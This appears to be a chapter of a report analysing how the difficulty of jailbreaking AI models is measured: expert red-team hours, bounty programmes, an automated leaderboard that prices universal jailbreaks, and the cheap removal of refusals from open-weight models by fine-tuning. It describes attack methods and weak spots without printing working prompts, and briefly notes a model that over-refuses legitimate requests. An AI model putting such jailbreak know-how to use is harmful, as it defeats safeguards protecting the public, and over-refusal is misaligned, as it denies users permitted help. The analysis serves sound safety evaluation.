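In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker's time costs more than the computing. Testers measure that time in expert hours. Companies and governments employ red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does, and record how long they take to find a working jailbreak. Published figures range from ten minutes to thousands of hours. Much of that range comes from differences in who did the testing and what they counted as success.

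### What the clock measures

Many of the publicly available figures come from the red team at AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team attacking a system that had refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied. An expert hour can therefore include a lot of automated work. Someone without the algorithm would have to write one or do the work by hand, and a measurement that starts when the test begins leaves out the time spent writing it.

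The testers also have years of practice. By the time Xander Davies, the team's leader, gave the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that July, the company's private testers also carry their techniques from one launch to the next. If testers improve as fast as safeguards do, the number of hours they need for an attack stays the same, even though a tester who had learned nothing new would need longer each time.

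Official testers often know things a criminal would not. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave it the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each message. An equally skilled outsider would have to infer all this from refusals and would probably need more hours than AISI did.

The time is measured until the tester has a universal jailbreak. For its best-known comparison, the UK AI Security Institute required an attack that makes the system comply at a high rate with requests its developer trained it to refuse. The institute warns that compliance does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. It used its stricter standard, which also covers accuracy, to compare providers and types of request. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team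 is working on better ones.

### AISI's record

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its figures therefore show how long it took to find one in each system. The table combines them with the results that OpenAI published for AISI's tests in 2026.

| System | Harmful requests | Expert time | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system of 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | The tester applied a public attack |
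| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The tester had to invent an attack |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | The developer had concentrated its defences here |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | |
| Recent models from two providers | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes for one, 5 hours for the other | The providers had invested different amounts in defence |
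| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" | AISI had inside information and tested in several rounds |

The often-quoted fortyfold improvement comes from the jump from ten minutes to seven hours. But the time needed also differs thirtyfold between two kinds of request on a single model, and tenfold between two providers' recent models. The fortyfold figure doesn't apply to AI systems in general. AISI reports much less progress outside biology and for some providers, whose systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. It also found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in a category the developer had tried to protect.

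The two results from 2026 concern cyberattacks, so they do not continue the biology series. The attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools and acted on its own. This is probably the attack that The Star mentions, which got hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Six hours would be a large improvement if Davies's ten minutes for "other" requests applied to hacking in 2025, but he does not break that category down.

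OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 safeguards after seeing the attack, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the update, and nobody published a figure for the updated ones.

The tests of GPT-5.6 provide more evidence about repairs, because AISI attacked again after OpenAI fixed what AISI had reported. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently with its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. So although each repair made a particular jailbreak useless, testers with this much inside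 information could often still find the next one in hours.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which were that the jailbreak get help the company's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches, which used the model's hidden reasoning and the company's internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Its account of the jailbreak tests doesn't give the number of expert hours or a result from AISI, so nobody can compare Astra with its predecessors on the same scale.

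### Capability or investment

Davies says that when he entered the field, people believed safeguards would improve by themselves as models became more intelligent, because a cleverer model should be better at recognising a trick. The UK AI Security Institute tested this idea by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan.

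The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The correlation was about 0.31. Davies points out that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the effect is tiny compared with a fortyfold change.

A low R² can also come from poor measurement, since random error in either quantity scatters the points around the line. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might show a closer relationship.

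The comparison between two kinds of request on the same model is more persuasive. A jailbreak for pathogen requests took about five hours and one for another kind of request took about ten minutes, although the model's intelligence was the same. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training for a narrow range of biological requests. Investment may not explain all of it, though. AISI notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying legitimate customers. Fewer legitimate customers ask about laboratory work on dangerous viruses than about computer security, so the same money may buy more protection against biological misuse.

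OpenAI's more recent models also support AISI's view. On a static set of jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July 2026, responded safely to 6% of attacks that sought high-risk biological help. OpenAI then improved its training against jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 97% of these attacks. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the new family, responded safely to 74%. Capability is unlikely to explain such a large change within a few months, especially since the cheapest new model did much better than the old flagship.

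OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Within the new family, the more capable models did better on biology, but on cyberattacks Luna scored 88% while the more capable GPT-6 Sol scored 80%. A static test also cannot measure how long a specialist would take to invent an attack that the test doesn't include.

If investment drives the gains, a developer can decide how much protection to add and where. In that case, the newest model from a company that spends little on safeguards may be easy to break, however capable it is.

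### Thousands of hours of bounty hunting

Some companies invite many outsiders to attack a system and offer them prizes. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first trial, in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000 each. To claim the full prize, a participant needed one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the system they attacked was a prototype that was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

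Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. The four received $55,000 in total from Anthropic. Anthropic reported that red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the successor system, which it described in January 2026. They found one vulnerability that the company rated high-risk, but no universal jailbreak.

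More recently, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, outside testers and bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one during its initial testing, according to the same digest. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a different claim from finding no universal jailbreak.

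These totals are much larger than AISI's seven hours, but they are sums over many people. The 3,000 hours come to about 16 per participant, and the 3,700 hours to about 11. If inventing a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous thought about the same system, 183 people working for 16 hours each may never manage it.

The people also differ in skill. If every hour of red-teaming had the same small chance of success, with an average of λ successes per hour, the probability of finding nothing in T hours would be e^(−λT). At a rate of one success per thousand hours, the chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours is e^(−3), or 5%, so Anthropic's first trial would have been good evidence that the true rate was lower. But even at one success per thousand hours, a tester who worked for seven hours would succeed less than 1% of the time, and AISI's specialists broke a leading system of the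 same period in a little over seven hours. The two systems may have differed in strength, and AISI's standard was not the same as Anthropic's, but the most likely explanation is that a specialist achieves in one hour what takes an ordinary participant many. Davies says that his team also attacked the Constitutional Classifiers and helped Anthropic fix some of the weaknesses they found.

A total number of hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hours were divided among the participants. If a developer is worried about the most skilled attackers, the hours that the best few participants needed matter more than the total. The demonstration is more informative for a developer worried about ordinary users, because 335 of its 339 participants failed to get all the answers even with a cash prize on offer.

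### Copying an attack and inventing one

AISI's fortyfold figure compares two different kinds of work, a flaw that more careful timing could not fix. The tester broke the earlier system in ten minutes by looking up a public attack and applying it, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the later system, which took seven hours. The ten minutes were spent almost entirely on using a known attack, while most of the seven hours went to discovering a new one.

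| | Discovery cost | Use cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | Unknown; someone else had already paid it | About 10 minutes, including the search for the public attack |
| Later system | Most of the 7 hours | Not reported |

A like-for-like comparison would need the missing entries. The person who invented the public attack may have spent an afternoon on it or a month. If it took seven hours, the discovery time did not change between the two systems. Once somebody has the new jailbreak for the later system, applying it may also take ten minutes.

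AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the change as "a 40x increase in time required to find biological misuse jailbreaks". The full report makes it clear that the first attack was already public, so the figure does not compare two discoveries, though the wording is easy to misread that way.

The figure still reflects a real improvement. The earlier system could be broken with an attack that anyone could look up, while the later one took a specialist most of a day to break. An attacker who can only copy would therefore have succeeded against the earlier system and probably failed against the later one, at least until somebody published the new attack. The figure of forty compares copying an attack on one system with inventing an attack on another, so it doesn't measure how much harder either copying or inventing has become. For the same reason, the two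 points are not a sound basis for extrapolating a trend.

Many attackers fall between those who copy jailbreaks and those who invent them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Finding combinations that work takes persistence more than originality, and a computer can do much of the searching. A system that resists each public jailbreak separately may still fail when an attacker combines two of them.

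### Shorter tests

The recorded hours also depend on how much time testers are given. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now have days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. The article is mainly about testers who measure what models can do, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreak testing. But both kinds of testers face the same pressures, such as the race to release models and their dependence on access that companies grant voluntarily.

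A short test may end before specialists find a jailbreak, in which case it cannot show how many hours one takes. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours of expert work to find. Two specialists will probably find nothing in three working days (48 hours between them) but will probably succeed in four weeks (320 hours). The short test supports only a lower-bound estimate of "more than 48 hours", but a reader may take "no universal jailbreak found" to mean that the system is secure. As safeguards improve, more tests will end without a jailbreak, and the published hours will increasingly reflect the length of the test rather than the strength of the system.

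A test in which no one breaks the safeguards can still be informative if the developer states how many specialists took part, how long each worked and what access they had. Readers can then distinguish a test that found nothing in 48 hours from one that found nothing in 320 hours.

Testing time has not shortened in every case. OpenAI gave its four private firms access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, more than a month before launch, and let them see how each layer of the safeguards responded. By contrast, AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although Anthropic had earlier given government researchers early versions of its safeguards and internal security information. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model. Testing after release can still find weaknesses, but the public is already using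 the system by then.

Gaps of this kind make AISI's record harder to extend. The institute has said it aims to publish its trends report regularly, and results from another pair of systems tested under the same conditions would be more useful than isolated figures from companies' own reports.

### From the specialist to everyone else

AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one its specialist invented. No fixed multiplier converts expert hours into novice hours, because a beginner who lacks an essential idea may never succeed, while another who finds a good tutorial may catch up within days. Results also varied widely in Anthropic's public demonstration, where a few participants succeeded within the week and nearly all the others remained far from a universal jailbreak.

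A novice who can copy a specialist's jailbreak doesn't need the hours it took to find. The specialist can also turn the method into a program, which keeps the skill available even when developers block a particular prompt. The UK AI Security Institute did this in February 2026 with its automated attack on the best-defended systems. Expert hours are therefore a good guide to how soon the first jailbreak will appear, but a poor guide to how many people will be able to use it. That number depends on whether the discoverer publishes the jailbreak, sells it, reports it to the developer or keeps it private.

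The attacker's other kind of expertise, knowledge of the field, matters less once the model complies with harmful requests. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an invented figure, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high rather than 4.7. Carrying out a feasible plan is also much harder than writing one. Still, the result suggests that a novice with a copied jailbreak could overcome some difficulties that would once have required a biologist's help.

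AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in offensive operations, so actual misusers can already get them to work. Using a jailbreak is not enough to show how skilled the criminals were at attacking AI models, because they might have spent weeks inventing it or copied it in a minute.

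## The dollar price of finding a universal jailbreak

Expert hours are hard to compare because the experts differ. An automated search avoids this problem, since a program can run the same attacks on every model and add up the cost. FAR.AI used this method in its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, to put a dollar price on finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The price was about $58 for the weakest model and more than $14,200 for the two strongest. These prices cover the search for the jailbreak. Once an attacker has it, each further answer takes only a query or two.

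### How the search worked

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by placing it inside a fictional document. The other 44 change the setting, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. A candidate jailbreak combines one of the 23 with some of the others, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations that tend to work.

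The targets were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for technical details with little use except to do harm, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

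Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried those candidates on all 72 requests in the domain and counted them as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 75%, or 54.

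### Which models broke

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random one, so the counts understate how much the expert helped. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar prices assume random search, and an attacker with this expert's judgement would need to test far fewer candidates.

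FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that much of the expert's advantage came from common sense, such as not combining two techniques that do the same job. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The success rates of the two pools had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and five domains.

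Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful help without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI sent it each of the 360 requests ten times without any disguise, it did so at least once on 15 of them. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and Sol, were protected in different ways. Anthropic's filters blocked every undisguised request before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's filters blocked most biological and cyber requests but almost no chemical ones, which Sol itself refused.

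FAR.AI had also tested the previous version, Grok 4.3. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. So SpaceXAI apparently made its model harder to break only for biology. Gleave says all the developers started with biology and that a safeguard needs about a year of testing and repair before it is reasonably robust.

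The same comparison cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI improved, because their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every candidate.

In August, F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. The July prices do not cover the models that Google and OpenAI have released since. For those models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates per attempt but not the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

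### The cost formula

Besides the averages in the table, Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would pay who tests candidates one at a time, in random order, and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The price per attempt is what the company charges for the tokens in one query and its answer. If a company halves its prices, the cost of breaking its model halves, even though the safeguards are the same.

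The number of attempts per candidate depends on how efficiently the attacker tests. He tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Each survivor gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. If a share s of the candidates survives, the average is 8 + 95s attempts per candidate, or 12.75 if 5% survive.

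The number of candidates an attacker should expect to try is the size of the pool divided by the number of jailbreaks in it. If a pool of 1,000 contains ten jailbreaks, that number is 100. The formula counts each candidate as a fraction of a jailbreak equal to its chance of passing both tests. A candidate that scored exactly 75% in FAR.AI's search counts as only about a third of a jailbreak.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful candidates resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates by the share of their techniques that both use. For n equally good jailbreaks with an average overlap of ρ, the factor is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Ten jailbreaks with no techniques in common give a factor of 1, ten identical ones give 10, and ten with an average overlap of one ninth give 2.

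With an invented price of $0.05 per attempt, 12.75 attempts per candidate, 100 candidates and a redundancy factor of 2, the cost is

$0.05 × 12.75 × 100 × 2 = $127.50

An attacker who skipped the quick test and made 103 attempts with every candidate would pay $1,030. The saving is similar in FAR.AI's own estimates. For chemical weapons, the quick test reduces the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

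The price depends on the attacker's procedure as well as the model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues varied the length of the quick test from one request to thirty, and the median price of breaking Grok across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323. Grok was the cheapest model to break at every setting, followed by Gemini.

### Why Grok has more than one price

The formula gives four prices for Grok 4.5, one for each domain in which it broke: $102 for chemical weapons, $136 for radiological and nuclear weapons, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks. All four are well above the headline price of $58, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it had spent on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found. Those figures imply that it spent about $3,650.

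That average counts every jailbreak fully, even one that barely passed or closely resembled another. It also pools all the domains, so a jailbreak counts if it works in any one of them. The formula instead prices a jailbreak for one chosen domain, adds the cost of confirming that it works reliably, and applies the redundancy factor.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but give different weakest domains for Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as the cheapest domain, at an average of $24, while the formula makes them the most expensive of the four. The redundancy factor may explain much of the reversal, because for a given overlap it rises with the number of jailbreaks found. With an average overlap of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 for ten jailbreaks and 3.9 for thirty, so finding three times as many lowers the price by only about a third.

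This factor probably doesn't belong in the cost for the attacker Timm and colleagues describe. If 30 candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker drawing at random will find one after about 33 draws on average, however similar the 30 are. Similarity matters more to an attacker with a different pool, which might lack the one technique that all 30 depend on. For an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit, the average of $24 is probably closer to the real cost than $206.

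### What "more than $14,200" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol. With zero jailbreaks in the pool, the formula gives an infinite price, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, to estimate a lower bound.

Suppose a share p of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random candidates include none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If n candidates all fail, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For 1,000 candidates, this limit is 0.3%, or one in 333. An attacker would then expect to try at least 333 candidates, so the cost of testing that many is a lower bound on the attacker's expected cost.

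This bound grows with the testers' effort. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 candidates and found nothing, the same rule would have given 3,333 candidates and a bound ten times as high, with no change in the safeguards. A later edition of the leaderboard might raise the figure to "more than $30,000" simply because the search was longer, so two lower bounds of this kind cannot show whether the cost of an attack is rising.

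Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k" if a jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong, because the rule of three puts a lower bound on the average cost over many attackers, and a lucky attacker can succeed on the first try. The highest success rate consistent with the bound is one candidate in 333. At that rate, an attacker's chances would be as follows.

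| Amount spent | Candidates tried | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| $1,420 | 33 | 10% |
| $7,100 | 167 | 39% |
| $14,200 | 333 | 63% |
| $42,600 | 1,000 | 95% |

Someone who spends the expected cost has about a 63% chance of success. If ten people each spend $1,420 and search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 63%. The true rate could be far below one in 333, or zero, which would lower all these chances. But a developer who worries about whether anyone will succeed has to consider how many people are trying, which an average cost per attacker does not show.

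The bound also covers only candidates that FAR.AI's toolkit could produce. AISI's testers, who had inside information and could invent attacks and adapt them to the target, often took only hours to find universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 to help with cyberattacks.

### One ceiling for different models

Timm and colleagues give the same figure of $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini. They do not explain why, even though the formula multiplies everything by the price per attempt, which should differ between companies.

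The figure also looks too high for at least one model. Testing 333 candidates with 103 attempts each takes about 34,300 attempts, so a total of $14,200 works out to 41 cents per attempt. FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most 9 cents each. At that price, the lower bound for biology on Grok would be about $3,100.

The quick test doesn't lower the bound either, although it should. If almost no candidates survive the first eight requests, the attacker makes about 8 requests per candidate instead of 103. That would reduce a bound of $14,200 to about $1,100. Perhaps Timm and colleagues calculated one bound for the most expensive model, without the quick test, and used it in every case.

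The ranking does not depend on the ceiling, because if universal jailbreaks had been as common for Fable 5 as for Grok, 1,000 random candidates would almost certainly have included some. But FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on the ceiling. If the formula is used for both models, $14,200 is 139 times the price for Grok's cheapest domain and 69 times the price for its most expensive. With a bound of $1,100, the ratios would be about 11 and 5.

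The models can also be compared without prices, by the share of random candidates that were universal jailbreaks. That share was 6.3% for Grok, 1.8% for Gemini and, with 95% confidence, less than 0.3% for each of the two strongest models. Universal jailbreaks were therefore at least 21 times as common for Grok as for either of the strongest models, and at least six times as common for Gemini.

### Successes that the grader missed

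FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade several hundred thousand answers, which were too many for people to read. The model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful detail, and an answer had to pass on all three to count as a success. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. It mistook only 2.3% of the failures for successes, but it missed 23.6% of the true successes. In biology, it missed 20 of the 60 true successes.

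A 75% bar is sensitive to such errors. If the grader missed the same share of successes for every jailbreak in a domain, a jailbreak would have to work on well over 75% of requests to score 75%.

| Domain | Share of true successes missed | True success rate needed to score 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 11% | 85% |
| Chemical weapons | 19% | 93% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 23% | 97% |
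| Explosives | 27% | 103%, which is impossible |
| Biological weapons | 33% | 113%, which is impossible |

A biological jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the passing threshold, and random variation would let it pass only about one time in twelve. If the miss rate were uniform, we would learn almost nothing about the safeguards from finding no universal jailbreaks in biology.

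The ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 suggest that the grader's miss rate is not uniform. If it were, about 120 of the expert's 500 candidates would have had to be flawless for ten to pass by luck. Random search also found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini, which would be almost as unlikely with a uniform rate. The grader probably misses mostly brief or borderline answers. Strong jailbreaks would get fuller answers, which the grader recognises, so the search would find them and undercount the weaker ones.

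The miss rate in biology may still have been higher than a third in the full search. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, FAR.AI hand-checked roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed. In biology, the human labellers overturned 20 of the 40 failures in the sample. Failures probably far outnumbered passes in the full biology search, and if so, missed successes would have made up a larger share of all successes there than in the sample.

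Other evidence suggests that the two weaker models do have stronger safeguards for biology than for the other domains. When FAR.AI sent its biological requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini could answer, and SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80%. Neither service blocked any of the cyber requests. A biological jailbreak is therefore probably harder to find than one for the other domains, but the grader's errors make "more than $14,200" an unreliable figure for biology on these models.

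Grader error is much less likely to explain the results for the two strongest models. The labellers hand-checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies, and found no successes. By the rule of three, the true share of successful answers was below about 3% for each of these earlier models.

### What the price leaves out

The formula counts only the target model's tokens, not the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. The launch announcement says that some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find online, but someone still has to write the program that combines and tests them. If this took two weeks at $60 an hour, both invented figures, it would cost $4,800, more than eighty times the price of the search. A second attacker with a copy of the program would avoid that expense.

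The attacker also needs a way to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. FAR.AI had to write a list of expected harmful details for each request, and paid specialists to review half of the requests. One person can read a few dozen answers to confirm a jailbreak, but testing hundreds of candidates requires an automated grader or many hours of reading.

The formula also omits the cost of accounts. Gleave says that resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account, and suggests that companies could require a deposit of, say, $500 before a customer may use the newest model. An attacker who needed 1,000 attempts and lost an account after every 250 would then forfeit up to $2,000 in deposits during a search that cost $50 in tokens.

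Other omissions make an attack look more expensive than it is. FAR.AI's candidates were all static, so none changed in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, though they expect these attacks to do best against the most robust models. After months of development, AISI's adaptive search needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries to break the filters it attacked.

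According to the interview's show notes, a determined expert needs weeks to break the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At $60 an hour, again an invented wage, three 40-hour weeks would cost $7,200, about half of FAR.AI's lower bound for random search. Hiring an expert could therefore be cheaper than random search even for the models that resisted every candidate.

A successful jailbreak may also make a model less accurate, so that the attacker pays for answers that do not work. Gleave cites a study from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, and more recent Anthropic work that found almost no loss in newer models. The loss may shrink as models become more capable, so developers should not count on it to make attacks more expensive.

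The developers may not have started from equal positions either. AI Frontiers reports that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many leading companies. A developer that has seen this red team's methods can fix the weaknesses those methods exploit, and its model would then do better on the leaderboard than against an unfamiliar attacker. The results are still useful for checking models against known attacks, which is the leaderboard's main purpose. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards based on the same techniques.

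### Bounties and exploit prices

Bug bounties offer another way to put a price on a jailbreak. If someone claims a prize, at least one person was willing to look for a jailbreak on the bounty's terms. If skilled people try and nobody claims the prize, finding a jailbreak is probably hard.

Nobody won the full $15,000 that Anthropic offered in 2024. A jailbreak could still have cost less than that to find, because participants who fail get nothing and so have reason to stop early. Someone who thinks they have a one in ten chance of winning can expect $1,500 on average. If they value their time at $60 an hour, it makes sense to stop after 25 hours. Bounty hunters may therefore give up long before they have put in $15,000 worth of time, although some continue for the challenge or the reputation.

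The conditions attached to a bounty also affect how much effort it attracts. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Some capable researchers object to promising indefinite silence, so the agreement reduces the effort a given prize attracts. Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, but doesn't pay for those reports. People who use the channel must have motives other than money, so their reports can't be used to estimate the price of a jailbreak.

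Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so there is no bounty to compare with FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking Gemini and Grok, the two models it broke.

Payments are also hard to compare because each company decides how serious a jailbreak is, often by private rules. Gleave says that one developer treated a jailbreak as a top priority, while another, shown the same kind of output, said that fixing it was not on its roadmap. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common rating system. If companies tied their payments to it, differences between bounties would depend more on the models and less on the companies' rules.

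The market for software exploits provides a different kind of price, the sale price. Criminals and governments buy "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and the interview's show notes describe jailbreaks as becoming similar assets. A sale price lies between what the seller spent finding the flaw and what it is worth to the buyer, which can be far apart. A jailbreak that cost $5,000 to find might sell for $100,000 if it gave the buyer help that no other model offered, but it would be worth little if the buyer expected the company to patch it within a day.

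Bounties have to compete with such sales. AI Frontiers cites a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, someone with bad intentions may sell one on a black market. Developers may therefore have to raise bounties as models become more useful to criminals, even if jailbreaks get no harder to find.

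## Access: open-weight models and the cheapest route to a capability

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker with an ordinary account, whose messages all pass through the model provider's filters. Other kinds of access leave fewer protections in place, and an attacker can switch to a model that is easier to attack and has the same capability. Either can bring the cost far below FAR.AI's figures for the best-defended models.

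### Four kinds of access

| Access | Protection that remains | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | Refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans | A jailbreak that gets past every layer, and spare accounts |
| Verified-user programme | Identity checks and logs, with looser filters | A convincing or stolen identity |
| Fine-tuning service | Screening of the training data, filters and logs | Training examples that pass the screening |
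| Downloaded weights | Whatever training has built into the parameters | Hardware, and some skill with published software |

A verified-user programme gives vetted customers, such as security firms, answers that the ordinary service refuses. An impostor who gets in needs little or no jailbreaking but runs a greater risk of detection, because the company has a name on file and can search its logs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company could host a model that never learned the dangerous material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. An outsider who jailbroke the model would then gain little.

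*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) cites an experiment from the same year in which fine-tuning a model on a tiny set of examples, through OpenAI's public service, undermined its safety training. Even harmless examples could weaken that training. OpenAI still runs the resulting model, so it can inspect the examples and keep its filters in place.

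An attacker who has a copy of the weights faces none of these checks, and the developer cannot patch that copy. The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones.

### What removing refusals has cost

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which included the most capable open-weight model of the day, on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. This took one GPU and cost less than $200, including generating the examples. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, refused 95% of 783 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and five of them afterward.

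Less than a year later, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported doing the same to Meta's next generation of models. Removing the refusals took five minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one.

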